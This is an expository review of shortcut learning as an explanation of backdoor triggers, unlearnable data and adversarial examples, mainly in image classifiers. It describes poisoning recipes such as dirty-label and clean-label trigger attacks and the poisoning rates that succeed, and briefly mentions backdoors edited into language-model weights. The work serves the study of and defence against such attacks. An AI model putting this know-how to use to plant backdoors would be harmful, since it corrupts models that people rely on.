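# Shortcut learning as an explanation of backdoors and adversarial perturbations, in classifiers and in generative models

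## What a shortcut is, and the attacks it is said to explain

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but not where the model is later used. Researchers know it best as a source of accidental failures, but several groups have also proposed it as an explanation of deliberate attacks on neural networks. These attacks include hidden triggers that switch a model's output and faint changes to photographs that spoil them as training data. Shortcut learning has also been proposed as a partial explanation of faint changes to an input that cause a trained model to make errors. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes. Generative models, which produce pictures or text, learn under different conditions, so the explanation may not apply to them.

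In the usual example, most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can get most of them right by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. The intended feature is the animal's appearance, which the designers meant the classifier to use. The link between grass and the label "cow" is a spurious correlation because it holds in the photographs but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. Grass is a shortcut because it predicts the label in training, is easy to fit, and stops predicting the label on pictures the classifier needs to get right.

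The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), and the evidence for it is thin. The researchers ran three pictures of cows through a commercial tagging service, which put "cow" among its top five labels for an alpine pasture but not for two seaside scenes. They tested more thoroughly how well a classifier recognizes wild animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19% of images wrong at the sites where it had trained and 41% at new sites. When they cropped the images to the animal, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, so the error rate still more than doubled at new sites with most of the background gone. Background probably accounts for part of the increase, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site.

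Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the class. It could have fitted the training images by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect it to use shape, but nothing in the data marks shape as the right rule. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its structure makes position hard to use, so which rules are easy to fit depends on the architecture as well as the data.

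Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same distribution as the training data (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., data) but fails on data from a different distribution (out-of-distribution, or o.o.d., data). Shortcuts differ from overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of individual training examples and fails even on new data from the same distribution. They call the property that the rule relies on a shortcut feature. Writers on attacks tend to call the feature itself the shortcut, which is more convenient when someone has put it there on purpose.

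Poisoning, the malicious alteration of training data, can make a model fail on ordinary pictures, which does not seem to fit this definition. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in a footnote to *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that poisoning changes the distribution of the training data, and so makes the clean test data out-of-distribution for the trained model. The unusual pictures are therefore in the training set, rather than in the test set as with the cow on the beach. This also gives a way to test whether a perturbation works as a shortcut. If it does, a model trained on perturbed pictures should do well on new pictures with the same kind of perturbation and badly on clean ones.

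The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a formal definition that covers both situations. Let $F_{\text{input}}$ be the features of the input, $F_{\text{relevant}}$ the subset relevant to solving the task as intended, and $c(f, y)$ a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a feature $f$ correlates with the target $y$. A correlation is spurious if $f$ lies outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The task determines which features are relevant. A classifier that tells land birds from water birds should ignore the water in the background, but one that sorts the same pictures by habitat should use it.

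The survey distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (water birds do live near water) from those that arise during data collection, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on photos of water birds. It places backdoor triggers in the second group. The attacker adds a new feature $f_{\text{adv}}$ to the input and distorts the sample so that $f_{\text{adv}}$ correlates with the target, although the two are not correlated in the world.

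### The attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can access.

A backdoor attack makes a model behave normally until its input contains a chosen trigger, which may be a pattern, a word or a phrase. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. They assumed that the user outsources training, so the attacker may alter the training data, the training settings or the finished weights. A weaker attacker can only add some samples with the trigger and a false label to data that the victim gathers. Both attackers want to control the output whenever the trigger appears while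 keeping accuracy high on clean inputs, since the user would otherwise reject the model. To use the backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into a test input. Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data.

Unlearnable data are training data with small perturbations added so that a model trained on them does badly on clean data. The attacker changes the training images but leaves the labels correct and does not control the training. This "attacker" is typically a person who does not want strangers to train on their photographs. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) presented the method as protection for personal data and tested it on face recognition. Yu and colleagues call it an availability attack, because it makes the data unavailable for learning. They say it differs from backdoors in that the perturbations are too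 faint to see and the advanced methods give each image its own perturbation, whereas a backdoor uses one trigger for many images.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly at test time so that a trained model gets it wrong. The attacker doesn't alter the training data or the training process. To find the right change, the attacker needs the model's weights, many queries to the model, or a substitute model on which to prepare an attack that may also work on the target. For example, stickers on a stop sign can fool a sign classifier that has no backdoor, but the attacker has to compute their pattern from what the classifier already responds to. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger freely and so make it less noticeable, as Gu and colleagues remark.

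A protective perturbation is a small change to an image, meant to spoil its use for fine-tuning or editing by a generative model. An artist, or the subject of a portrait, adds it before publishing the image. If someone fine-tunes a text-to-image model on a few such images, training it a little further so that it can draw the person or imitate the style, the perturbation is a change to training data, much as with unlearnable data. If someone gives the image to an already trained model to edit, the perturbation is a change to a test input.

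### Training in outline

A classifier turns an image $x$ into a probability for each class. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, summed over labelled examples. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero once that probability is near one, regardless of which features of the image the network used. The gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score for the correct class is $p_y(x) - 1$, so the corrections to the network also shrink. Geirhos and colleagues write that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. Much of the shortcut explanation relies on this property of cross-entropy and on simplicity bias, the general tendency of training to find simple functions. Language models that generate text usually train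 on cross-entropy too, with the next word or word-piece as the label.

Diffusion models, which generate by starting from noise and removing it step by step, have a different loss. Training mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into an image at a randomly chosen level $t$, and the network estimates that noise from the mixture $x_t$, often also given a caption $c$. The loss is the squared error $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \rVert^2$ over the whole image, or over a compressed version of it. There is no class label that a faint pattern could predict, and a good estimate in one region does not make up for a bad one elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues argue that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in them, though this alone does not guarantee that it generalises to other distributions. A planted perturbation is one of those variations. The form of the loss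 therefore does not determine whether a diffusion model will ignore the perturbation, reproduce it or come to depend on it.

Adversarial training is a modified procedure, mostly for classifiers. For each example the trainer first searches for the small perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then updates the network on the perturbed example with its correct label:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le r} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

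Here $r$ is the largest perturbation that the trainer allows for. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the three classes of defence against adversarial examples that have proved resilient, though it requires heavy computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean data. It also helps test the shortcut explanation, because a feature that a perturbation of size $r$ can erase or reverse no longer helps to lower the loss. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) showed that adversarial training can break the protection provided by the noise of *Unlearnable Examples*, as expected if ordinary training had relied on faint planted features. The same paper also presents noise designed to counter adversarial training, so this test has limits.

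### Four claims

One can attribute almost any model failure to a learned shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as tests on worst-case out-of-distribution data, and a successful attack as an indication that something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring. If a successful attack were enough evidence, no such attack could count against the explanation. The explanation becomes testable when split into four claims, each of which could be false while the others are true.

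1. The added feature predicts the training target. It would count against this if the perturbations alone, without the pictures underneath, carried no information about the labels and the attack worked anyway.

2. The added feature is easier to fit than the intended features. Contrary evidence would be a network that picks up the added feature later than the intended ones, or that needs more capacity to fit it, and still ends up relying on it. This is a live possibility. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites work in which models took shortcuts that were not inherently easier to learn.

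3. Training relies on the added feature at the expense of the intended ones. A model that trained on the altered data and still classifies clean images well would count against this. So would a model that fails on clean images although its inner layers still separate them by class, because it would then have learned the intended features after all.

4. That reliance causes the attack's effect. Here the contrary evidence would be an intervention: somebody stops the model from using the feature, and the damage remains.

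A backdoor attack succeeds only if the model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs, so the intended features must survive training, and the trigger can displace them only in inputs that contain it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives this narrower account, in which the model maps inputs with the trigger to the target label regardless of their content. The paper also complicates the idea of a single added feature, because in its analysis the trigger shifts the network's internal representation of an image in a certain direction, and other perturbations that cause a similar shift can set off the same backdoor.

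Making a trigger easier to see in training can make the attack less effective. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) varied the strength of a small corner patch in the training images of a standard image classifier. As the patch grew stronger, the attack's success rate peaked and then declined. A stronger patch is presumably easier to fit, so ease of fitting cannot be the only factor that determines the attack's success.

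Shortcut learning cannot explain some backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes language models whose backdoors come from direct editing of the weights. In these models the attacker writes the association into the parameters, so it does not arise from a tendency to learn easy features during training.

The explanation needs a larger adjustment to cover adversarial examples. Nobody has added anything to the training data, so the four claims have to be about features that were already in the natural data. These features, which the literature calls non-robust, would be patterns that predict the label, that the network learned for that reason, and that a small perturbation can reverse. Vassilev and colleagues list reliance on them as a possible explanation of adversarial examples, and Geirhos and colleagues say that adversarial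 examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning. The caution seems right. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows fails when a cow is on a beach, whereas a non-robust feature might predict the label in every untampered photograph and fail only where an attacker has altered the picture. Whether it is then a shortcut depends on whether altered pictures belong to the data that matter.

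## Why training favours features that are easy to fit

The second and third claims are about what gradient descent does when several features predict the same label. A classifier with two inputs and no hidden layer shows much of the mechanism and is simple enough to solve by hand.

### A classifier with two features

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let every training input be $y(1, 3)$. Either coordinate gives the label without error, and the second is simply three times as large. Logistic regression computes a score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts its sign. The margin $m$ is the score multiplied by $y$, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Here $m = w_1 + 3w_2$, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and in the limit of small steps gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

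$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = \frac{3}{1+e^{m}}.$$

If both weights start at zero, the second is always three times the first, so the weights are $c(1, 3)$ for some number $c$ that grows during training. The margin is $c + 9c = 10c$, and the larger feature contributes 90% of it. A feature three times as large has nine times the influence because its contribution is its size times its weight, and its weight is also proportional to its size.

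Suppose the larger feature is the planted one. If its sign is reversed in a test input, as in $y(1, -3)$, the margin is $c - 9c = -8c$ and the model makes an error. If the feature is absent, as in $y(1, 0)$, the margin is $+c$ and the model is still correct, so relying on a feature does not by itself make a model fail when that feature is missing.

This matters because the attacks resemble different tests. An image with a trigger for the wrong class is like the reversed input, and the model's heavy reliance on the trigger is enough to explain the error. A clean image given to a model trained on unlearnable data is like the input with the feature removed, since nothing in it points to the wrong class. Explaining why the model fails on clean images requires a stronger version of the third claim, in which training leaves the intended features unlearned or too weak to outweigh whatever else the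 model responds to.

The equations show how this could begin. Both weights grow in proportion to $1/(1+e^m)$, the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong label. The larger feature raises $m$ quickly and so slows the growth of both weights. At $t = 100$ the smaller feature's weight is 0.69, but it would be 4.57 without the larger feature.

The perturbations in many of these attacks are too faint to see, but they need not be the smaller feature, because small changes to many pixels add up. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Changing each by 6/255, or about 0.024, moves the image a distance of $\tfrac{6}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.3$. If every image in a class gets the same pattern, they all move in the same direction, and a linear detector can sum the evidence from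 all 3,072 numbers.

To see how strong that evidence is, suppose that pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. The pattern would change each pixel by a tenth of a standard deviation. Images would also have a standard deviation of 0.25 along the direction of the pattern, but the pattern would shift them by five times that amount. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to have similar values, so photographs vary less along patterns that alternate quickly from pixel to pixel, and such a pattern would stand out even more. Yu and colleagues found that the perturbations of several availability attacks are almost linearly separable, meaning that a linear model can sort almost all of them into the right classes.

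### Simplicity bias

Logistic regression always gives the smaller feature some weight, but a network with hidden layers may give a harder feature almost none. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed this with data whose features differ in simplicity, measured by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, along which the two classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

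One of their datasets has 50 coordinates, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slab, and each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly. They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on it, then scrambled some coordinates at test time by swapping in values from other examples. With the linear coordinate scrambled, the networks ranked the two classes no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). With all the slab coordinates scrambled, the ranking stayed perfect (an AUC of 1.0). A wide network still did not use the complex features when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy on the complex ones, so neither limited capacity nor a shortage of data explains why the other networks did not use them.

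The networks' raw scores hardly changed, which is the stronger evidence that they ignored the slabs. A perfect ranking alone would not prove this. In the two-feature example, the classifier uses the smaller feature, but scrambling that feature still leaves every prediction right because the margin falls only from $10c$ to $8c$.

Shah and colleagues then built images by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, always a zero for cars and a one for trucks. Four standard deep networks reached 100% accuracy on these images, and scrambling the photographs did not change their scores. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone. The experiment is close to the situation the shortcut explanation requires, except that the digit is as conspicuous as the photograph.

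Networks can rely on the feature that is easier to fit even when it is the worse predictor. In one test, the linear coordinate allowed only 95% accuracy, while the other coordinates, with seven slabs each, allowed 100%. Small fully connected networks still relied on the linear coordinate and stayed at about 95% on test data. Adversarial training did not lead networks to use the complex features in these datasets either.

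Only part of this has been proved. Shah and colleagues prove the bias for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Their data have $d$ coordinates, of which one is linear, one is a 3-slab and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate, which barely change from their starting values. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later gave a more general definition of the bias and proved it for networks of the same depth. The results on deeper networks are measurements on artificial data, and Shah and colleagues conjecture that they apply more widely.

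### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) attribute the neglect of weaker features to the way cross-entropy's corrections shrink, as given by the factor $1/(1+e^m)$ in the equations above. They borrow a thought experiment about a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks every best move. Learning the arrows does no harm in itself, but once the network has learned them, the loss no longer pushes it to learn chess. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

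For the formal version, Pezeshki and colleagues take the limit of a very wide network, in which the parameters hardly move and the output is approximately linear in them. This is the neural tangent kernel regime, named after the function (the kernel) that then governs training. In it, a "feature" $j$ is one of a set of perpendicular directions in the network's gradients, with a strength $s_j$, and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to it. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

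$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

that is, if making $i$ stronger reduces what the network finally learns of $j$. They prove that the stronger of two weakly coupled features starves the other when such a network trains on a two-class task with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. Their features are not input coordinates. The two coordinates of the earlier example always occur together and would count as one feature, so the example shares the mechanism but falls outside the theorem.

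They also tested the idea by replacing the usual penalty on the network's weights with one on its outputs, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \hat y \rVert^2$, which in the linearised theory removes the coupling between features. They used Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in two classes (0–4 and 5–9). The colour agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of training images, depending on the subset, but in only 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy and the new penalty 68.4%, while a network trained on grey digits got 73.0%. On coloured images with no digit, both networks trained on coloured digits scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour. The penalised network's predictions from colour were less confident, and the researchers argue that it had learned the shapes as well. This supports the view that weak gradients, rather than a lack of information, had limited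 how well the ordinary network learned the shapes. The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers tuned every method with access to the test environment.

The effect also appeared in a ResNet-50, a common deep image network, that sorted celebrity portraits by hair colour. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. A variant of the penalty, with four settings to tune, raised accuracy on the least accurately classified group from 40% to 83%.

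### Predictivity and availability

Colored MNIST cannot show that networks relied on colour because it was easier to fit. Colour also predicted the labels better in training, with an accuracy of 80% or more, while digit shape could reach at most 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. Any good statistical method would have relied on colour. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, which is the probability that its sign matches the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Roughly, the first claim about attacks is about predictivity and the second is about availability.

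They generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature that predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more accurate. They embedded both in inputs of 100 numbers and scaled up the shortcut's part to make it more available. After training a network on 3,200 examples, they tested it on a grid of 900 points and compared its reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier. The difference, which they call the shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to 1.

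When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. With enough amplification, they did so even when that feature was less predictive, and the bias reached 0.53 in one illustrated case. Deeper networks were more biased towards a shortcut that was amplified 64 times and right 85% of the time.

The same preference appeared in images. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, learned from pictures of a circle and a square in which each shape's colour was one of the two features. It favoured the colour of the shape that covered four times as many pixels, even when that colour predicted the label less well. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than the background's predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better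 at recognising birds on mismatched backgrounds. If the number of pixels matters this much, a pattern spread over the whole image should be easier to fit than an equally faint patch in one corner.

Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased, whereas the two-feature example gave a nine-to-one split, mostly because the data differ. In their data neither feature is always right, so the classes overlap, and logistic regression has a single best set of weights. If a feature is made three times larger, training eventually gives it a third of the weight and the predictions stay the same. In the example, a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, so no set of weights is best and the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Gradient descent then tends towards the direction with the largest margin, which depends on the features' sizes. A pattern that marks every training image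 of each class also lets a linear model separate the classes perfectly.

They also prove, in the wide-network limit, that a linear network has no availability bias and a ReLU network does. The linear half says less than it seems to. The linear predictor in their derivation weights each feature by its size, just as the example does. Their measure comes out as zero because rescaling a feature, as they model it, only multiplies the predictor's whole output by a constant. For the ReLU network, let $a_i$ be a feature's amplification and $\mu_i$ a quantity that grows with its predictivity. The bias then has the sign of

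$$(a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2)(a_1 - a_2),$$

with a positive sign meaning a bias towards the more available feature. For equally predictive features that are not equally available, it is always positive. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes little variation within classes, so it supports the direction of the measured effect better than its size.

A feature can also be available because it is frequent. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse a linear network trained with squared error on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters defined by the shortcut. The network's output splits into components, and the error in each shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is training time, and $\lambda$ is larger for directions towards clusters with more examples. The network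 therefore learns the shortcut first. Similarly, with many backdoors, the loss on poisoned examples falls faster than the loss on clean ones.

An early lead need not last, but Lim and colleagues prove that in their setting part of it does. If the cluster centres $\mu_k$ lie at right angles, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ is, apart from its sign,

$$w_k = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{v + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

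where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $v$ is the average variance within clusters. Take two centres of length 1, one with 90% of the data and one with 10%. If $v = 1$ the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, but if $v = 0.01$ they are 0.99 and 0.91. Frequency thus gives a lasting advantage only when examples vary within their clusters. The preference for common features also does not depend on the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy, since the loss here is squared error.

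Lim and colleagues rely on measurement for nonlinear networks. They added a 3 × 3 patch to one corner of the image for 95% of the digits in one class and 5% in the other, much as a backdoor attacker might. In a small convolutional network, the components with the largest $\lambda$ responded mainly to the patch.

### Whether the early preference lasts

In these accounts, the network initially learns the intended feature more slowly than the shortcut, and it is unclear whether the intended feature later comes to dominate. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this depends on randomness in training. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the network's parameters towards the intended ("core") feature or towards the shortcut. An example's payoff is the drop in its own loss, and strategies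 with higher payoffs spread. Assuming that separate subnetworks for the two features have already formed, they prove that the shortcut strategy dominates in the long run if every update uses the whole training set, while the core strategy dominates if updates use small random batches.

Their experiments use a version of Colored MNIST in which colour matches the label 90% of the time. Colour accounts for 25.4% of the variance in the raw images and digit class for 16.6%. Much of the variance attributed to digit class is probably also due to colour, because 90% of the digits in a class share the same colour. The network learned colour first and the digits later, as the account predicts. Test accuracy was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with full batches, but the test images had the same link between colour and label as the training images, so this gap is weak evidence about reliance on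 colour. They also found that a direct measure of shortcut bias fell as batches got smaller, which is more relevant.

This evidence does not justify expecting small batches to undo a planted shortcut. Colour predicts the wrong label for a tenth of these training images, so a network must use something besides colour to fit them. In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple feature fits every example, and their networks ignored the complex features despite being trained on small batches. Perturbations that cover a whole training set are closer to Shah and colleagues' data.

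Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, examined what happened to the intended features inside trained networks. One task was to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. A coloured patch appeared beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the researchers mapped the image regions that drove it and scored it by the share that fell on the patch. When they inserted a patch into images of malignant lesions, a ResNet-18 classified only 37% of them correctly. Switching off the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised this only to 40%.

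Retraining only the final layer, on data balanced between the groups, raised the accuracy to 71%. The average neuron score only fell from 0.40 to 0.39, so the network still encoded the patch but combined its neurons differently. A pruning method that removed 48% of the network reached a similar accuracy, 73%, but cut the score to 0.18. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore contain quite different amounts of shortcut information. Information about the patch and the lesion was also partly entangled, since removing the connections that encoded the patch lowered accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 57% to about 49%.

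These networks retained the intended features, which fits poorly with the extreme neglect that Shah and colleagues measured. One reason could be that the patch marked only some of the benign images. But Le and colleagues also trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. The network still recognised 34% of land birds over water and 22% of water birds over land, whereas a classifier that used only the background would have scored close to zero. All their networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so the surviving features may have come from ImageNet rather than from the later training.

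## Backdoor triggers in classifiers

In a training set of 50,000 photographs in ten equal classes, the size of CIFAR-10, an attacker might pick 500 images that do not show birds, add the same small patch (the trigger) to a corner of each, and label them all "bird" (the target class). The trained network should still classify ordinary pictures correctly, but classify anything with the patch as a bird. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, calls this a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model puts in the target class, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on test images without the trigger.

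### False labels

In the 500 poisoned images, the intended features indicate a different class from the label. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how poorly such labels fit the images. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 images and ranked all 50,000 by their loss under a classifier trained on 1,024 clean images. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

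A network that learned only to recognise animals would therefore fit 49,500 images and fail on the other 500. If it gave "bird" a probability of 0.001 on each of those 500, the loss would be 6.9 per poisoned image, which adds 0.069 to the average over the whole training set. This small amount would be most of the loss left once the network had fitted the clean images. The correction from each poisoned image would be close to its maximum, and it grows as the network gets better at recognising the true animal. In gradient starvation, by contrast, learning one feature lowers the loss and so weakens the training signal for another.

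The network can reduce the remaining loss by learning that the patch means "bird", or by memorising the 500 images one by one from their individual details. Memorising them would give the attacker nothing, because those details do not recur in new pictures. A linear model shows why training tends to favour the patch. Suppose that each poisoned image contains the patch, with size $a$, and one detail of its own, with size $b$, and that all these directions are perpendicular. Every poisoned image increases the weight on the patch, but only one increases the weight on each detail. If the weights start at zero and there are $n$ poisoned images, the patch supplies a share

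$$\frac{na^2}{na^2+b^2}$$

of the score that the two together contribute. A patch one-tenth the size of the details supplies 83% of it when $n = 500$, but only 5% when $n = 5$. Real networks are not linear, and the patch must also outweigh the evidence from the animal. Still, repetition can make a faint trigger easier to fit than hundreds of separate exceptions.

The four claims fit this case only loosely. The patch does predict the training label, but it hardly matters whether it is easier to fit than the intended features, since those cannot fit the poisoned images at all. The alternative to learning the patch is memorising those images. Training also does not favour dropping the intended features, because the network needs them to classify the other 49,500 images. The claim that reliance causes the attack's effect is nearly true by definition, because the effect is that the network classifies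 images with the patch as "bird".

Gu and colleagues also ran an attack on handwritten digits in which they labelled every digit carrying the trigger patch as the next digit up. If all digits are equally common, the patch helps predict the label only once the network has also recognised the digit. The attack worked, although the network could not have used the patch to bypass the intended features.

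### Correct labels

In the clean-label version, 500 of the 5,000 bird images carry the patch. The bird and the patch now predict the same label, so the classifier can use either the intended features or the trigger, and each of the four claims can be tested.

Turner and colleagues found that the simplest clean-label attack mostly fails. Even when they put the trigger on a quarter of the images in the target class, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They argue that the network can classify correctly labelled images by their content, so training does little to make it associate the trigger with the label. If the target class is birds, most bird images have no trigger, so the network must learn to recognise birds anyway, and that also lets it fit the bird images with the trigger. An easily fitted trigger may therefore not be learned if it is rare and the intended features already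 fit the images that carry it.

The researchers then made the poisoned images harder to classify. They either used an image generator to shift them slightly towards another class, or added small perturbations that raised the loss of a separately trained classifier. The images still looked like the target class. Both methods produced working backdoors. This is good evidence that the trigger competes with the intended features, since the network learned the trigger after the researchers weakened those features.

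In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 5% of the training set. Accuracy on triggered test images fell from about 87% to 42% in a clean-label attack with adversarial perturbations, but only to 72% in a variant without them. They ran these attacks to test a defence, so the comparison gives a rough idea of the perturbations' effect but may not isolate it.

Attacks that keep the correct labels also need more poisoned images to work reliably. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks, each of which poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10. The four dirty-label attacks succeeded on 97% to 99.9% of test images, and the two clean-label attacks on 54% and 62%. With 10% poisoning, both clean-label attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. If that 10% is a share of the whole training set, it includes every image in the target class,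 so the classifier would have no untriggered examples of that class to learn from.

### How early networks learn the trigger

Li and colleagues also measured when a network learns the trigger. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, using nine attacks in turn. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones over the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Of the three slower attacks, one overlays a wave pattern on images of the target class and two work on the network's internal features. The loss tended to fall faster for more successful attacks. For the corner-patch attack from BadNets, it also fell faster when the researchers poisoned more images, as the linear model above would suggest.

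*DLP* (2024) reports the same pattern in training accuracy for BadNets and a clean-label attack. It used the same kind of network and the same dataset, so it confirms the finding without extending it much.

These curves support the claim that triggers are easy to fit, but the comparison is biased towards that result. Clean training sets include difficult images, as Li and colleagues point out, and these raise the average clean loss, while the poisoned images all share one simple cue. Comparing the poisoned images with the easiest clean images would be more informative.

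Li and colleagues also note contrary evidence from Shen and Sanghavi (2019), who found that networks were more accurate on clean images early in training. They suggest this could be because that study covered only simple BadNets attacks. But Li's network learned BadNets, among other attacks, within two epochs, so something else must explain the disagreement. One possibility is the number of poisoned images, since a trigger that appears in few images gets less reinforcement.

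Poisoned images have a low average loss, but individual ones can still be hard to find. After 20 epochs of ordinary training, only 26% of the 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, compared with 10% of the whole set. By then the network had also fitted many clean images. Li and colleagues therefore changed the loss so that training pushed an example's loss back up whenever it fell below 0.5. Poisoned images still dropped below this level, and with this change all 500 images with the lowest loss were poisoned.

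They then trained the network to raise its loss on those 500 images and lower it on the rest. The success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to 3%, even though about 4,500 poisoned images remained in the training set. Deleting the 500 images and retraining left the success rate at 100%. Unlearning 500 images thus undid what the network had learned from thousands of others, as one would expect if it had learned the same rule from all of them. Across ten attacks, average success fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, although one attack that mixes existing image features still succeeded 30% of the time. This result is weaker evidence about causes, because the procedure directly trains the network not to give the target label when the trigger is present, which would remove the effect whatever had produced it.

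### Spare capacity

A network can learn a trigger without losing accuracy only if it has enough capacity for both tasks. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this idea for two-class problems in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Their learner chooses from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers and may output any that makes no errors on the training data. Clean inputs follow a distribution $D$, and a classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ gives their true labels. The trigger must leave an input's true label unchanged.

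They define memorisation capacity as the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that the learner can label at will without changing its behaviour on clean data. Formally, $\mathcal{H}$ can memorise $k$ sets on top of $h^*$ if there are non-empty sets $X_1, \ldots, X_k$, no two of which overlap, such that for every choice of labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k \in \{-1, +1\}$ some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

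$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1.$$

The capacity is the largest such $k$. For backdoors, the relevant sets are those the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to inputs outside the target class. The main result is that a backdoor attack is possible if and only if the capacity for these sets is at least one.

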